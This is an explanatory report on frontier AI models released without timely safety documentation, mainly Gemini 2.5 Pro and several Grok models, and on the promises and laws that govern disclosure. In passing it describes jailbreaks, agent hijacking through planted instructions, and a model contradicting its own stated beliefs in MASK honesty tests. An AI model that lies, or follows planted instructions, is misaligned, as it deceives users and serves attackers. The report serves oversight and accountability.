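# Outside safety testing of frontier AI models released without safety documentation

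## Safety documentation and the models released without it

A frontier AI model is one at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Companies that build these models usually publish a document with each release describing the model's risks and the tests they ran on it. Since early 2025, companies have released several leading models without this document or weeks before publishing it. Outsiders, including security firms, academics, government institutes and private individuals, have tested these models.

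Safety documentation is whatever a developer publishes about a model's risks and the tests the developer ran. It is usually a model card or system card, which describes one model's uses, limits, safety tests and safeguards. Developers use the two names loosely. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a "model card" in the text. A newer form is the transparency report, which the California law SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish when they deploy a new model.

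### What a card contains

In July 2023, Google and several other leading AI companies promised at the White House to report their safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where publication would be responsible. They also promised to report significant performance limits, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reproduces the wording. The promise covered major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, which left room for later argument.

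xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is short enough to walk through. It opens with refusals. xAI assembled thousands of requests that the model ought to turn down, in six languages, and had another language model decide whether each reply was a refusal. A model in that role is a judge model. xAI then repeated the requests with jailbreaks added. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Some of these sat in the user's message and others in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer gives the model before the user's message. Grok 4 answered almost none of the plain requests and at most 1% of those with a jailbreak. Testers often call such a figure the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful test requests for which they obtained a harmful answer. The wider practice of deliberately trying to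 make a model behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses, is red teaming.

Grok 4 can also work as an agent, using software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It complied with 14% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. AgentDojo, another public set, measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to make it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time. xAI tested honesty with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The tester asks the model something in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, asks again in a neutral setting, and compares the two replies. Grok 4 contradicted its own stated belief in 43% of cases.

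A dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model could help someone do, for example in biology or hacking, not what it refuses to do. xAI removed the safeguards for these tests. The text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test cover problems in laboratory experiments with viruses. On these, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in its consumer version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. It solved 43% of the 40 hacking challenges in CyBench. xAI cautions that a high score means a model is more capable of enabling weapons development, but "not necessarily increased risk".

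xAI put a refusal policy into the system prompt and added input filters, separate programs that block certain requests before they reach the model. The filters cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI judged the remaining risk low for both malicious use and loss of control. It did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities, on the grounds that governments restrict the relevant information and the raw materials are hard to obtain.

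All of these are scores from a developer testing its own work. Outsiders can repeat AgentHarm, AgentDojo, MASK and CyBench, which are public, and compare the results, but they can't rerun the refusal test because xAI keeps the requests private.

The length of a model card is a poor guide to how much it says about safety. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX acquired it), is 22 pages long, but about the first 13 deal mostly with coding, office work, AI research and web search. SpaceXAI writes that the document's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities.

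### What a reader cannot know without a card

For example, someone who asks Grok 4 a dangerous virology question normally meets both the refusal policy and the filter. If no answer comes back, the tester may be unable to tell which of them blocked it, and cannot observe the 71% result that xAI obtained because it could switch off its own safeguards. xAI also writes that it deployed narrow filters because of the model's strength in biology. Without the card, an outsider knows neither how strong the model is in biology nor why the filter exists, and so cannot judge whether the filter is adequate for a model that strong.

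Outsiders can examine a model without the developer's safeguards if it is released with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run or alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way. xAI offers Grok 4 through its apps and an interface for business customers (an API), where the company controls the filters.

Without a model card, readers also lack more basic facts about a model. While Grok 4 had no card, the newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* listed its architecture, training methods, training data and knowledge cutoff as undisclosed. A card can also omit information. xAI writes that it gave third-party evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 for red teaming and an audit of deceptive behaviour, but it does not name the evaluators or report their findings.

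### Seven releases

The table lists seven releases from 2025 and 2026 whose safety documentation came late or not at all. Where a document is dated, the gap is measured to that date, which may differ slightly from the day the document went online.

| Model | Developer | Launch | First safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Peer-reviewed paper, 18 September 2025 | About 8 months |
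| Deep Research | OpenAI | Early 2025 | System card, weeks after launch | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No card; OpenAI said none would follow | None to count |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Model card, "last updated" 20 August 2025 | At most 42 days |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 17 February 2026 (public beta) | System card, 7 April 2026 | 49 days |
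| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 8 July 2026 | Model card, 14 July 2026 | 6 days |

The figure for R1 depends on what counts as a safety document. The technical paper DeepSeek published with the model in January 2025 described training R1 for harmlessness, but it had no section on safety and reported no safety tests. DeepSeek then submitted the work to *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to reviewers' comments by clarifying, among other things, the model's training data and safety. *Nature* published the paper in its 18 September 2025 issue (CDMHub, 2025).

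The revised text, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes an ethics and safety statement and a supplement with safety benchmarks, multilingual tests and jailbreak tests. It rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as superior when a separate "risk control system" is running. The second rating offers limited reassurance because people who download the open-weight model can run it without such a system. The paper also warns that further training by others could undo the model's safety protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. The longest gap in the table therefore ended with a document that independent referees had read, unlike a self-published card.

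OpenAI appears in the table twice. It published the card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out research on the web, weeks late, according to Nolan and Kahn. For GPT-4.1, it decided not to publish a card. OpenAI launched the model on 14 April 2025, at first only through the developer interface, as Willison (2025) records in *GPT-4.1*. The next day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI would publish no separate card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The White House promise gives this argument some support, because it covered only models beyond the state of the art. But this leaves OpenAI to judge which of its models count, and by its own account GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a Safety Evaluations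 Hub, with a plan to publish internal safety results more often, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported.

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, during a dispute over whether the company had broken its promises. Meta did publish a safety report for its Llama 4 models that same spring, but critics complained that it was short and lacked detail, problems that prompt publication would not have fixed.

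The 42 days for Grok 4 are an upper limit, because the card is marked "last updated" on 20 August and xAI may have posted an earlier version. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI had published nothing by 17 July, eight days after launch, and did not reply when asked whether a card existed. xAI had not joined the White House promise, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which committed it to being open about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

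The start date is the weak point for Grok 4.20. It comes from a single news page, *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet*, and marks a beta, which a developer might not consider a full release. The public could still use the model, though, and the beta label makes little difference to someone exposed to the model's faults.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model* date the launch of Grok 4.5 to 8 July 2026. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, dates the public launch to 9 July, with access a day earlier through Cursor, a coding tool whose maker had helped train the model. Park reported that SpaceXAI had released no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. That was correct at launch, but the company's card is dated 14 July, six days after the earlier launch date and five days after Park's.

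SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July, six days after the first version. Both versions give Grok 4.5, with its standard safeguards off, a score of 80.4% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software flaws. The first version ranked Grok 4.5 highest and listed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, with a footnote explaining that Opus had refused the tasks. Drawing on other developers' own system cards, SpaceXAI changed the Opus score to 78.1% in the revision and listed two models above Grok 4.5. The revision also appears to contain a copying error. It gives the same two scores, 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5, for a web research test and an unrelated database test, although the first version gave Grok 4.5 a score of 85.3% on web research. Anyone who quotes a card should note which revision they used.

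### What a missing report can mean

When a developer releases a model without a report, it may have done no safety testing, it may have tested and kept the results private, or it may be late with a report it means to publish. Outsiders can't tell which on launch day. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", and a model card did follow. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that xAI had done no safety testing on Grok 4. He wrote that it had run dangerous capability evaluations, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied, "One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly". An outside test can't answer these questions either, because it shows only how the tested version behaved on the day of the test. If a model gives dangerous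 advice, its developer may never have tested for the problem, or may have measured it and accepted it. A refusal doesn't show that the developer tested for it either.

### Who the outside testers are

An outside tester is anyone who tests a model after release without being employed or commissioned by its developer. This excludes the evaluators to whom xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20. Security firms can test soon after a launch, and many sell protection against the kind of fault they report. Academics are slower and more likely to publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can bring in specialists for biology or hacking tests that few private testers could run safely. Some also test before release by arrangement with the developer, as the UK institute did with earlier Gemini models. Individual testers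 range from hobbyists to researchers at rival companies, and they sometimes find behaviour that no standard test would have looked for. Within days of Grok 4's launch, for example, Marks pointed to examples of the model looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering on political subjects.

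## Checking what was published and when: Gemini 2.5 Pro

An outsider can begin checking a new model before sending it a single request. The first task is to establish what the developer published and what it had promised to publish. It has four steps:

1. Fix the date on which the public could first use the model.
2. Save a dated copy of every safety document, and a new copy each time the developer changes it.
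3. List the promises the developer had made, in their exact words.
4. Compare the documents with the promises, item by item.

Each step can go wrong, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how.

### Fixing the release date

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Anyone could use it free of charge from that day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI has an interest in an early date, but Google's own documents support that date. Google's first model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April and describes a model called "Preview", but its benchmark scores come from a model whose identifier ends in "exp-03-25", the experimental release of 25 March. In a footnote to a later version of the card, Google said it now used the name "Experimental (03-25)"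 for the model it had previously called "Preview".

The label affects the calculated delay. PauseAI dates the "Preview" to 16 April, the same day as the card, so a tester who counts from the release of the version named on the card's cover would find no delay. By then, the public had been using the model for 22 days.

### Saving every version

Google revised the card several times. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* links to two archived snapshots of the same web address, from 17 April and 2 May. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers". Without the earlier snapshot, PauseAI would have had trouble proving that the original card did not mention external testers. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of AI agents, also includes archived links, one beside each live link.

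The developer's own records may not help. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, gives one date for each card, and the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. Someone relying on that date would calculate a gap of 94 days.

Scores can change between versions too. In the April card, Google reported five automated safety scores as differences from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unsafe answers had fallen by 3.6 percentage points for text requests and by 4.2 for requests with images. In Google's 9 May version, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the figures for the same March model were 7.0 and 0.8. The gain in following instructions while remaining safe shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google explained that it had improved its tests, so the two sets of results were not directly comparable. This is reasonable, but anyone quoting a safety score for Gemini 2.5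 Pro has to say which card it came from.

Neither version gives the underlying rates, so a fall of 3.6 points could be from 5% unsafe answers to 1.4%, or from 40% to 36.4%.

### The promises, and whether they set a deadline

Google had made three sets of voluntary promises, none of them legally binding. At the White House in July 2023, it promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This covered "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The newsletter Transformer quoted both phrases within days of the launch and argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly qualified, since Google's announcement called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". That argument is hard to dispute, because a company can't easily advertise a model as the best available and also claim it is behind the frontier for reporting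 purposes.

Google also agreed to a code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. Nolan and Kahn write that the code included a promise to report publicly on advanced systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed in Seoul in May 2024, go further. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, and to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks. They could withhold details of their safety work where publication "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they still promised to share those details with their home government. Google did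 not rely on this exception in any of its reported statements about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of this wording says how many days a company has to publish. The White House text ties a report to each "release", but it doesn't say the two must come out together, though a reader could fairly expect that. In the Seoul text, "before deploying" applies to assessing risks, and the duty to report has no date. A company that finished its tests in March and published the results in April could claim to have kept to the letter of both. Even PauseAI accepts some of this. It accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the commitment on risk assessment, and of an explicit violation only for not saying whether governments had tested the model.

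The promises are much more detailed about what a report should contain than about when it should appear, so the April card's contents are a better test than its publication date of whether the promises were kept.

### What the April card contained

The card has a cover and seven numbered pages. The first four deal with the model's design, training data, hardware and benchmark scores, and the safety section starts on the fifth. There Google lists the kinds of test it ran, including human and automated red teaming and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out to inform the release decision. The five automated scores are the only safety results with numbers. For the assurance evaluations, Google reports "low violation rates" without giving the rates. It names over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations, and concedes that refusals can still sound "preachy".

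Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he saw two possible explanations for the missing results: Google might not have finished its safety testing, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

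*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reports that other experts also found the card too thin to judge the model's risks. They objected that it didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's procedure for checking whether a model is close to enabling severe harm. A copy of the card dated 16 April names the framework in a single bullet point but gives no results under it. The lack of results supports the substance of their objection, but they were wrong that the card didn't mention the framework, unless Google added the bullet point later without changing the date. A tester who saves a copy on the day a card is published can check for such a change.

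The table sets the first card and the version of 9 May against what Google had promised in Washington and Seoul.

| Promised content | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Five automated scores, as differences from an older model | Five automated scores, from revised tests |
| Dangerous capabilities | Framework named, no results | Results in four areas |
| Limits on performance | General ones, such as hallucination | The same |
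| Societal risks such as bias | Nothing | Hate speech on a list of prohibited content, no discussion of bias |
| Results of adversarial testing | Red teaming mentioned, no results | Red teaming mentioned, no results |
| Role of outside actors | Nothing | External testers mentioned, without names or results |

### What May and June added

The important additions came before June. The 9 May card has a long section on the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the level.

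Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it passed an alert threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches the critical level in that area if it can significantly assist high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the critical level, and it promised to test more often and work faster on safeguards.

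The most consequential fact missing in April was that the model had set off one of its developer's early warnings. The public was already using the model and learned of the warning no later than 9 May, 45 days after launch. People may have learned somewhat sooner, because TIME describes the update that first mentioned external testers as also covering hacking.

The results in the other areas were less striking. Google's experts found the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects more detailed than its predecessor's, but judged that it still didn't consistently help a user past the main obstacles to building a weapon. The model solved 2 of 5 challenges testing whether it could act covertly, and 2 of 11 testing whether it could understand and exploit its own situation.

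The card also gives conflicting results for AI research tasks. A summary table gives the model an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution, while the text gives "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance". Google notes that it recalculated the table using the method of METR, a research organisation, and the sentence in the text seems to be left over from before that change.

In late June, Google published a longer technical report on the whole model family and revised the card again. The final card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), has no "Preview" in its title and refers readers to the report for details. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the report itself, describes the design and training of the models. In it, Google claims large improvements in helpfulness and tone over earlier generations and repeats that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level. The main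 dangerous capability results were already public by then. PauseAI found that none of the documents up to June named the external testers or stated whether governments had been involved.

### Google's defence

Google's first argument, in its 2 April statement, was that it had tested the model before release. The spokesperson specified "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Nothing in the record contradicts this. But the statement leaves out the framework evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, and Google's documents don't show when these took place.

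In the April card, Google did list these tests among those "held prior to release". But the card is about the "Preview", so "release" could equally mean the one on 16 April or the one in March. Google dropped the words "prior to release" from the same passage in the May version, though this may only be an edit. In May, Google also wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google could therefore have released the model before testing it for dangerous capabilities without breaking its own framework. Bankston's suspicion that the tests were unfinished remains unproven, but nothing Google has published rules it out.

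Google's second argument was about the model's status. Its head of product for Gemini said in early April that there was no model card because the release was "experimental". TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google planned to publish one later. After the card appeared, Google called the model a "preview" and said it would publish a full report "once per model family", when the final version was ready. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

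Critics replied that anyone could already use the model. Google was also promoting it to college students in the United States. The White House promise covers "public releases" and, in the wording quoted above, makes no exception for experimental ones. A developer also decides when the experimental stage ends, and it may never end. Google DeepMind's index lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, the company released "as an experimental model only".

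Bankston also worried that a single report per model family might cover none of its specialized variants. Developers often train a released model further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the result can behave quite differently from the original.

OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Google's defence was about timing, and that argument no longer applied once the final version came out. OpenAI argued that it did not have to publish a report at all, because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The scope clause in the White House promise gives that position some support, but it is weak as a safety argument. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the threshold for concern. Without a report, nobody outside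 OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below that threshold.

### Outside tests during the 22 days

There seem to have been few outside safety tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Promptfoo (2025), a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, published an evaluation labelled March 2025. The evaluation gives no test date, but if the label is right, the work took less than a week. Promptfoo sent the model more than 1,600 test requests in 39 categories and counted 65.8% of the answers as acceptable. The model did best on hate speech and violent crime, passing 86.67% of the tests in each. It did worst on a collection of jailbreaks, passing none of the tests, and it passed 40% of the tests on disinformation campaigns.

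These numbers are given to two decimal places but are less exact than that. The category scores that Promptfoo highlights are all consistent with 45 requests per category. If so, a single answer changes a score by over two points, and the margin of error on a score of 40% is about 14 points either way. The categories also mix serious harms with matters such as protecting a company's brand, so the remaining 34.2% is not an attack success rate. Promptfoo reports three critical findings in one place and "no critical vulnerabilities" in another, apparently because it used two different rating schemes.

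Even a better test of this type would have missed the cybersecurity warning, because it measures refusals and Google's alert concerned the model's capabilities. Promptfoo's result was useful to a business deciding whether to build on Gemini, but it couldn't replace the missing model card.

Public pressure produced more information than testing did. Transformer criticised the missing card within days of the launch, and reporters questioned Google from the start of April. This pressure may have had little effect on the card's publication, as Google had already promised one by 2 April. It is a more plausible explanation for Google's later disclosures about external testers. Google first mentioned them less than two weeks after critics had attacked the card, and it identified some of them only when politicians became involved.

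### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, the thin first card and Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

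They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would end the argument over "experimental" releases. They also asked it to publish safety reports on a set timetable, which would add the deadline missing from the commitments. Finally, they asked it to name the government bodies and other third parties that tested each released model, and to give the dates of the testing.

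Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting, was keeping its public commitments, and had had Gemini 2.5 checked by third parties, including the UK institute. A spokesperson told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the UK institute had received the model only after the 25 March release. The institute's work therefore can't have informed the decision to release. That alone doesn't break the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". It is more doubtful whether Google kept the commitment to explain the role of outside actors, because it gave this explanation five months after launch and in answer to a journalist.

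### Google's later models

Google handled its next major release more cautiously. In its May 2025 blog post *Gemini 2.5*, the company announced that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August.

For 2026, Google DeepMind's index lists cards for Gemini models from Gemini 3.1 Pro, dated 19 February, to Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October. The index doesn't show how promptly Google published them, because it gives the date of each card's latest update and no launch dates. A card dated on launch day was on time, but a later date could mean either that the card was late or that Google revised it after publishing it on time. Only a copy saved on launch day would show which.

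## Checking what the law requires at release

The voluntary promises set no deadline, so Google could argue about when its report was due. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Five of the seven late or missing reports described earlier concern models released in 2025, so the law can apply only to the other two, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5.

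A missing report breaches the act only if the model and its developer both fall within the act's definitions, the developer has "deployed" the model, and the developer has not yet published the required information. Outsiders can check some of these conditions far more easily than others.

### Which developers and models the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act's text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting all companies under common control.

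The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. They also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Outsiders can usually estimate a company's revenue, but the computing power used to train a model is harder to estimate. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale" family, presumably meaning 1.5 trillion parameters, and describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5. A common rule of thumb assumes six operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, used in training. By that rule, a model of this size passes 10²⁶ operations after about 11 trillion tokens. But Park describes Grok 4.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some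 of its parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. If a tenth were active, the model would need about 110 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶ operations. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 gives neither the number of active parameters nor the amount of training text.

The legislature seems to have foreseen the problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

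Only large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and states that it complies with the act. This is good evidence that xAI considers itself a large frontier developer, but it doesn't show that any particular Grok model passes the threshold.

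### What counts as deployment

California law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition has no exception for models labelled "preview" or "experimental", so Google's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would be weak there if it relied only on the label.

An exception covers access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Giving a safety tester early access clearly qualifies. A public beta is harder to classify, because the company wants feedback but most users want the product. A court would have to decide which purpose was primary, and would probably look at whether the company advertised the beta, charged for it or limited the number of users.

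### What the developer must publish

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, every frontier developer's basic transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could meet these requirements in one page without reporting any safety tests.

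Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their framework. They can put these in a model card. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A model card can therefore satisfy the law without covering bias, self-harm or most of the other subjects that outside testers examine.

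Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A tester who finds a gap in a card should look for this description. Without it, the developer will find it harder to defend the gap as a redaction.

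A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the act sets no penalty for them if they don't.

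### Grok 4.20: a possible breach

The card for Grok 4.20 came 49 days after the public beta of 17 February 2026. Before calling this a breach, an outsider would need to know:

- whether training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- whether it was a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one;
- whether the beta's primary purpose was something other than evaluation;
- whether the February date is right;
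- whether xAI had published the required information somewhere else by that day.

The second point is the easiest, because xAI calls Grok 4.20 its "latest model" in the card and describes training it from the first stage onwards, which makes it hard to present as a small update. The act also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. xAI's framework contains no such test, which may itself be a shortcoming.

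xAI's best defence is probably the beta label. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*, a documentation page for business customers, lists the model as generally available from 14 April, a week after the date on the card. If that was the first deployment, the card was on time. The difficulty for xAI is its own card, where it wrote on 7 April that the model was "publicly available" through its consumer apps, without calling it a beta or a test.

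A breach is plausible but unproven. The computing power remains undisclosed, and ruling out an earlier report would require archived copies of xAI's website from February.

### Grok 4.5: a shorter delay but a stronger case

The delay for Grok 4.5 was only six days, but SpaceXAI would have more trouble explaining it. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the model was available that day in the company's coding tool, through its developer console and on every Cursor plan, at a listed price per token. The model was therefore available for use, and it had no beta label that SpaceXAI could cite to argue otherwise. Park gives a slightly later launch date, but this makes no difference because the act has no grace period.

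The evidence that SpaceXAI published nothing sooner is weaker. Park found no card at launch, and Osmani, a software engineer, wrote around then that he would like to see the model's safeguards and governance published. The company published an announcement with a benchmark chart, and a full check would compare that announcement with the statutory list. The computing power is unknown here too. If the model passed the threshold and the announcement lacked the risk summaries, the report was late, though the attorney general could still treat a six-day delay as a minor violation.

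A card can be published on time and still leave out items the act requires, so the table compares the first version of each card with the act's list.

| Required content | Grok 4.20 card, 7 April | Grok 4.5 card, 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| Website and means of contact | Website and email address | Web addresses, no contact details |
| Release date | None | None |
| Languages | Five named, "several dozen others" | No list |
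| Types of output | Text, plus images through a separate tool | Primarily text |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk assessments and results | Weapons, hacking and manipulation tests, linked to the framework | Weapons and hacking tests, no mention of the framework |
| Third-party evaluators | Tested an early version; no names or findings | No outside safety evaluators mentioned |

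Neither card gives the release date, which outsiders need to judge whether a report was late. Some of the omissions look trivial, and SpaceXAI may give this and the other missing details elsewhere on its website.

The last two rows matter more. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" without stating the threshold. The framework allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it would pass if the card and the framework refer to the same test, but the card doesn't make clear whether they do.

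The framework's other limit requires a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test to be below 50%. SpaceXAI reports 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but that figure comes from a modified version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, so readers can't tell how the model did on the test named in the framework.

SpaceXAI documented its next model, Grok 4.6, more quickly. The card is dated 12 August 2026, the day the company placed the model on the EU market. The company revised the card five days later and added a list of changes, including corrected results for hacking, self-harm and honesty.

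### The EU, New York and Illinois

Under the EU's AI Act, most safety information goes to the regulator rather than the public, so a missing public model card is not in itself a breach. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must prepare technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce those risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The public is entitled to much less, chiefly a summary of the training content. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model, and to publish a summary of the report if that is needed to deal with the risks.

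The training summary can still help an outsider. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated to cover Grok 4.6, names the company's EU representative, based in Tallinn, and gives 12 August as the date Grok 4.6 went on the EU market. The Californian cards lack a dated statement like this from the developer. The summary also describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. The EU duties begin when a model reaches the EU market, so the July launch of Grok 4.5 didn't trigger them because, as Axios reported, the model was not yet available there.

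New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, a requirement that California considered and dropped. Neither law took effect in time to cover any of the seven releases.

### Foreign developers of open-weight models

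The EU rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers that release their weights under a free and open licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still provide the training summary and have a copyright policy.

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or for open weights, and the act's terms "copying" and "modification" describe what people do with downloaded weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) addresses its advice on the act to companies that do business in California, a narrower group than developers whose models can be downloaded there. New York's RAISE Act covers models deployed or operating in the state, so it too can apply to developers abroad. In practice, a state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business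 in the United States. An audit of the kind Illinois requires would be even harder to carry out, because the auditor needs the developer's cooperation.

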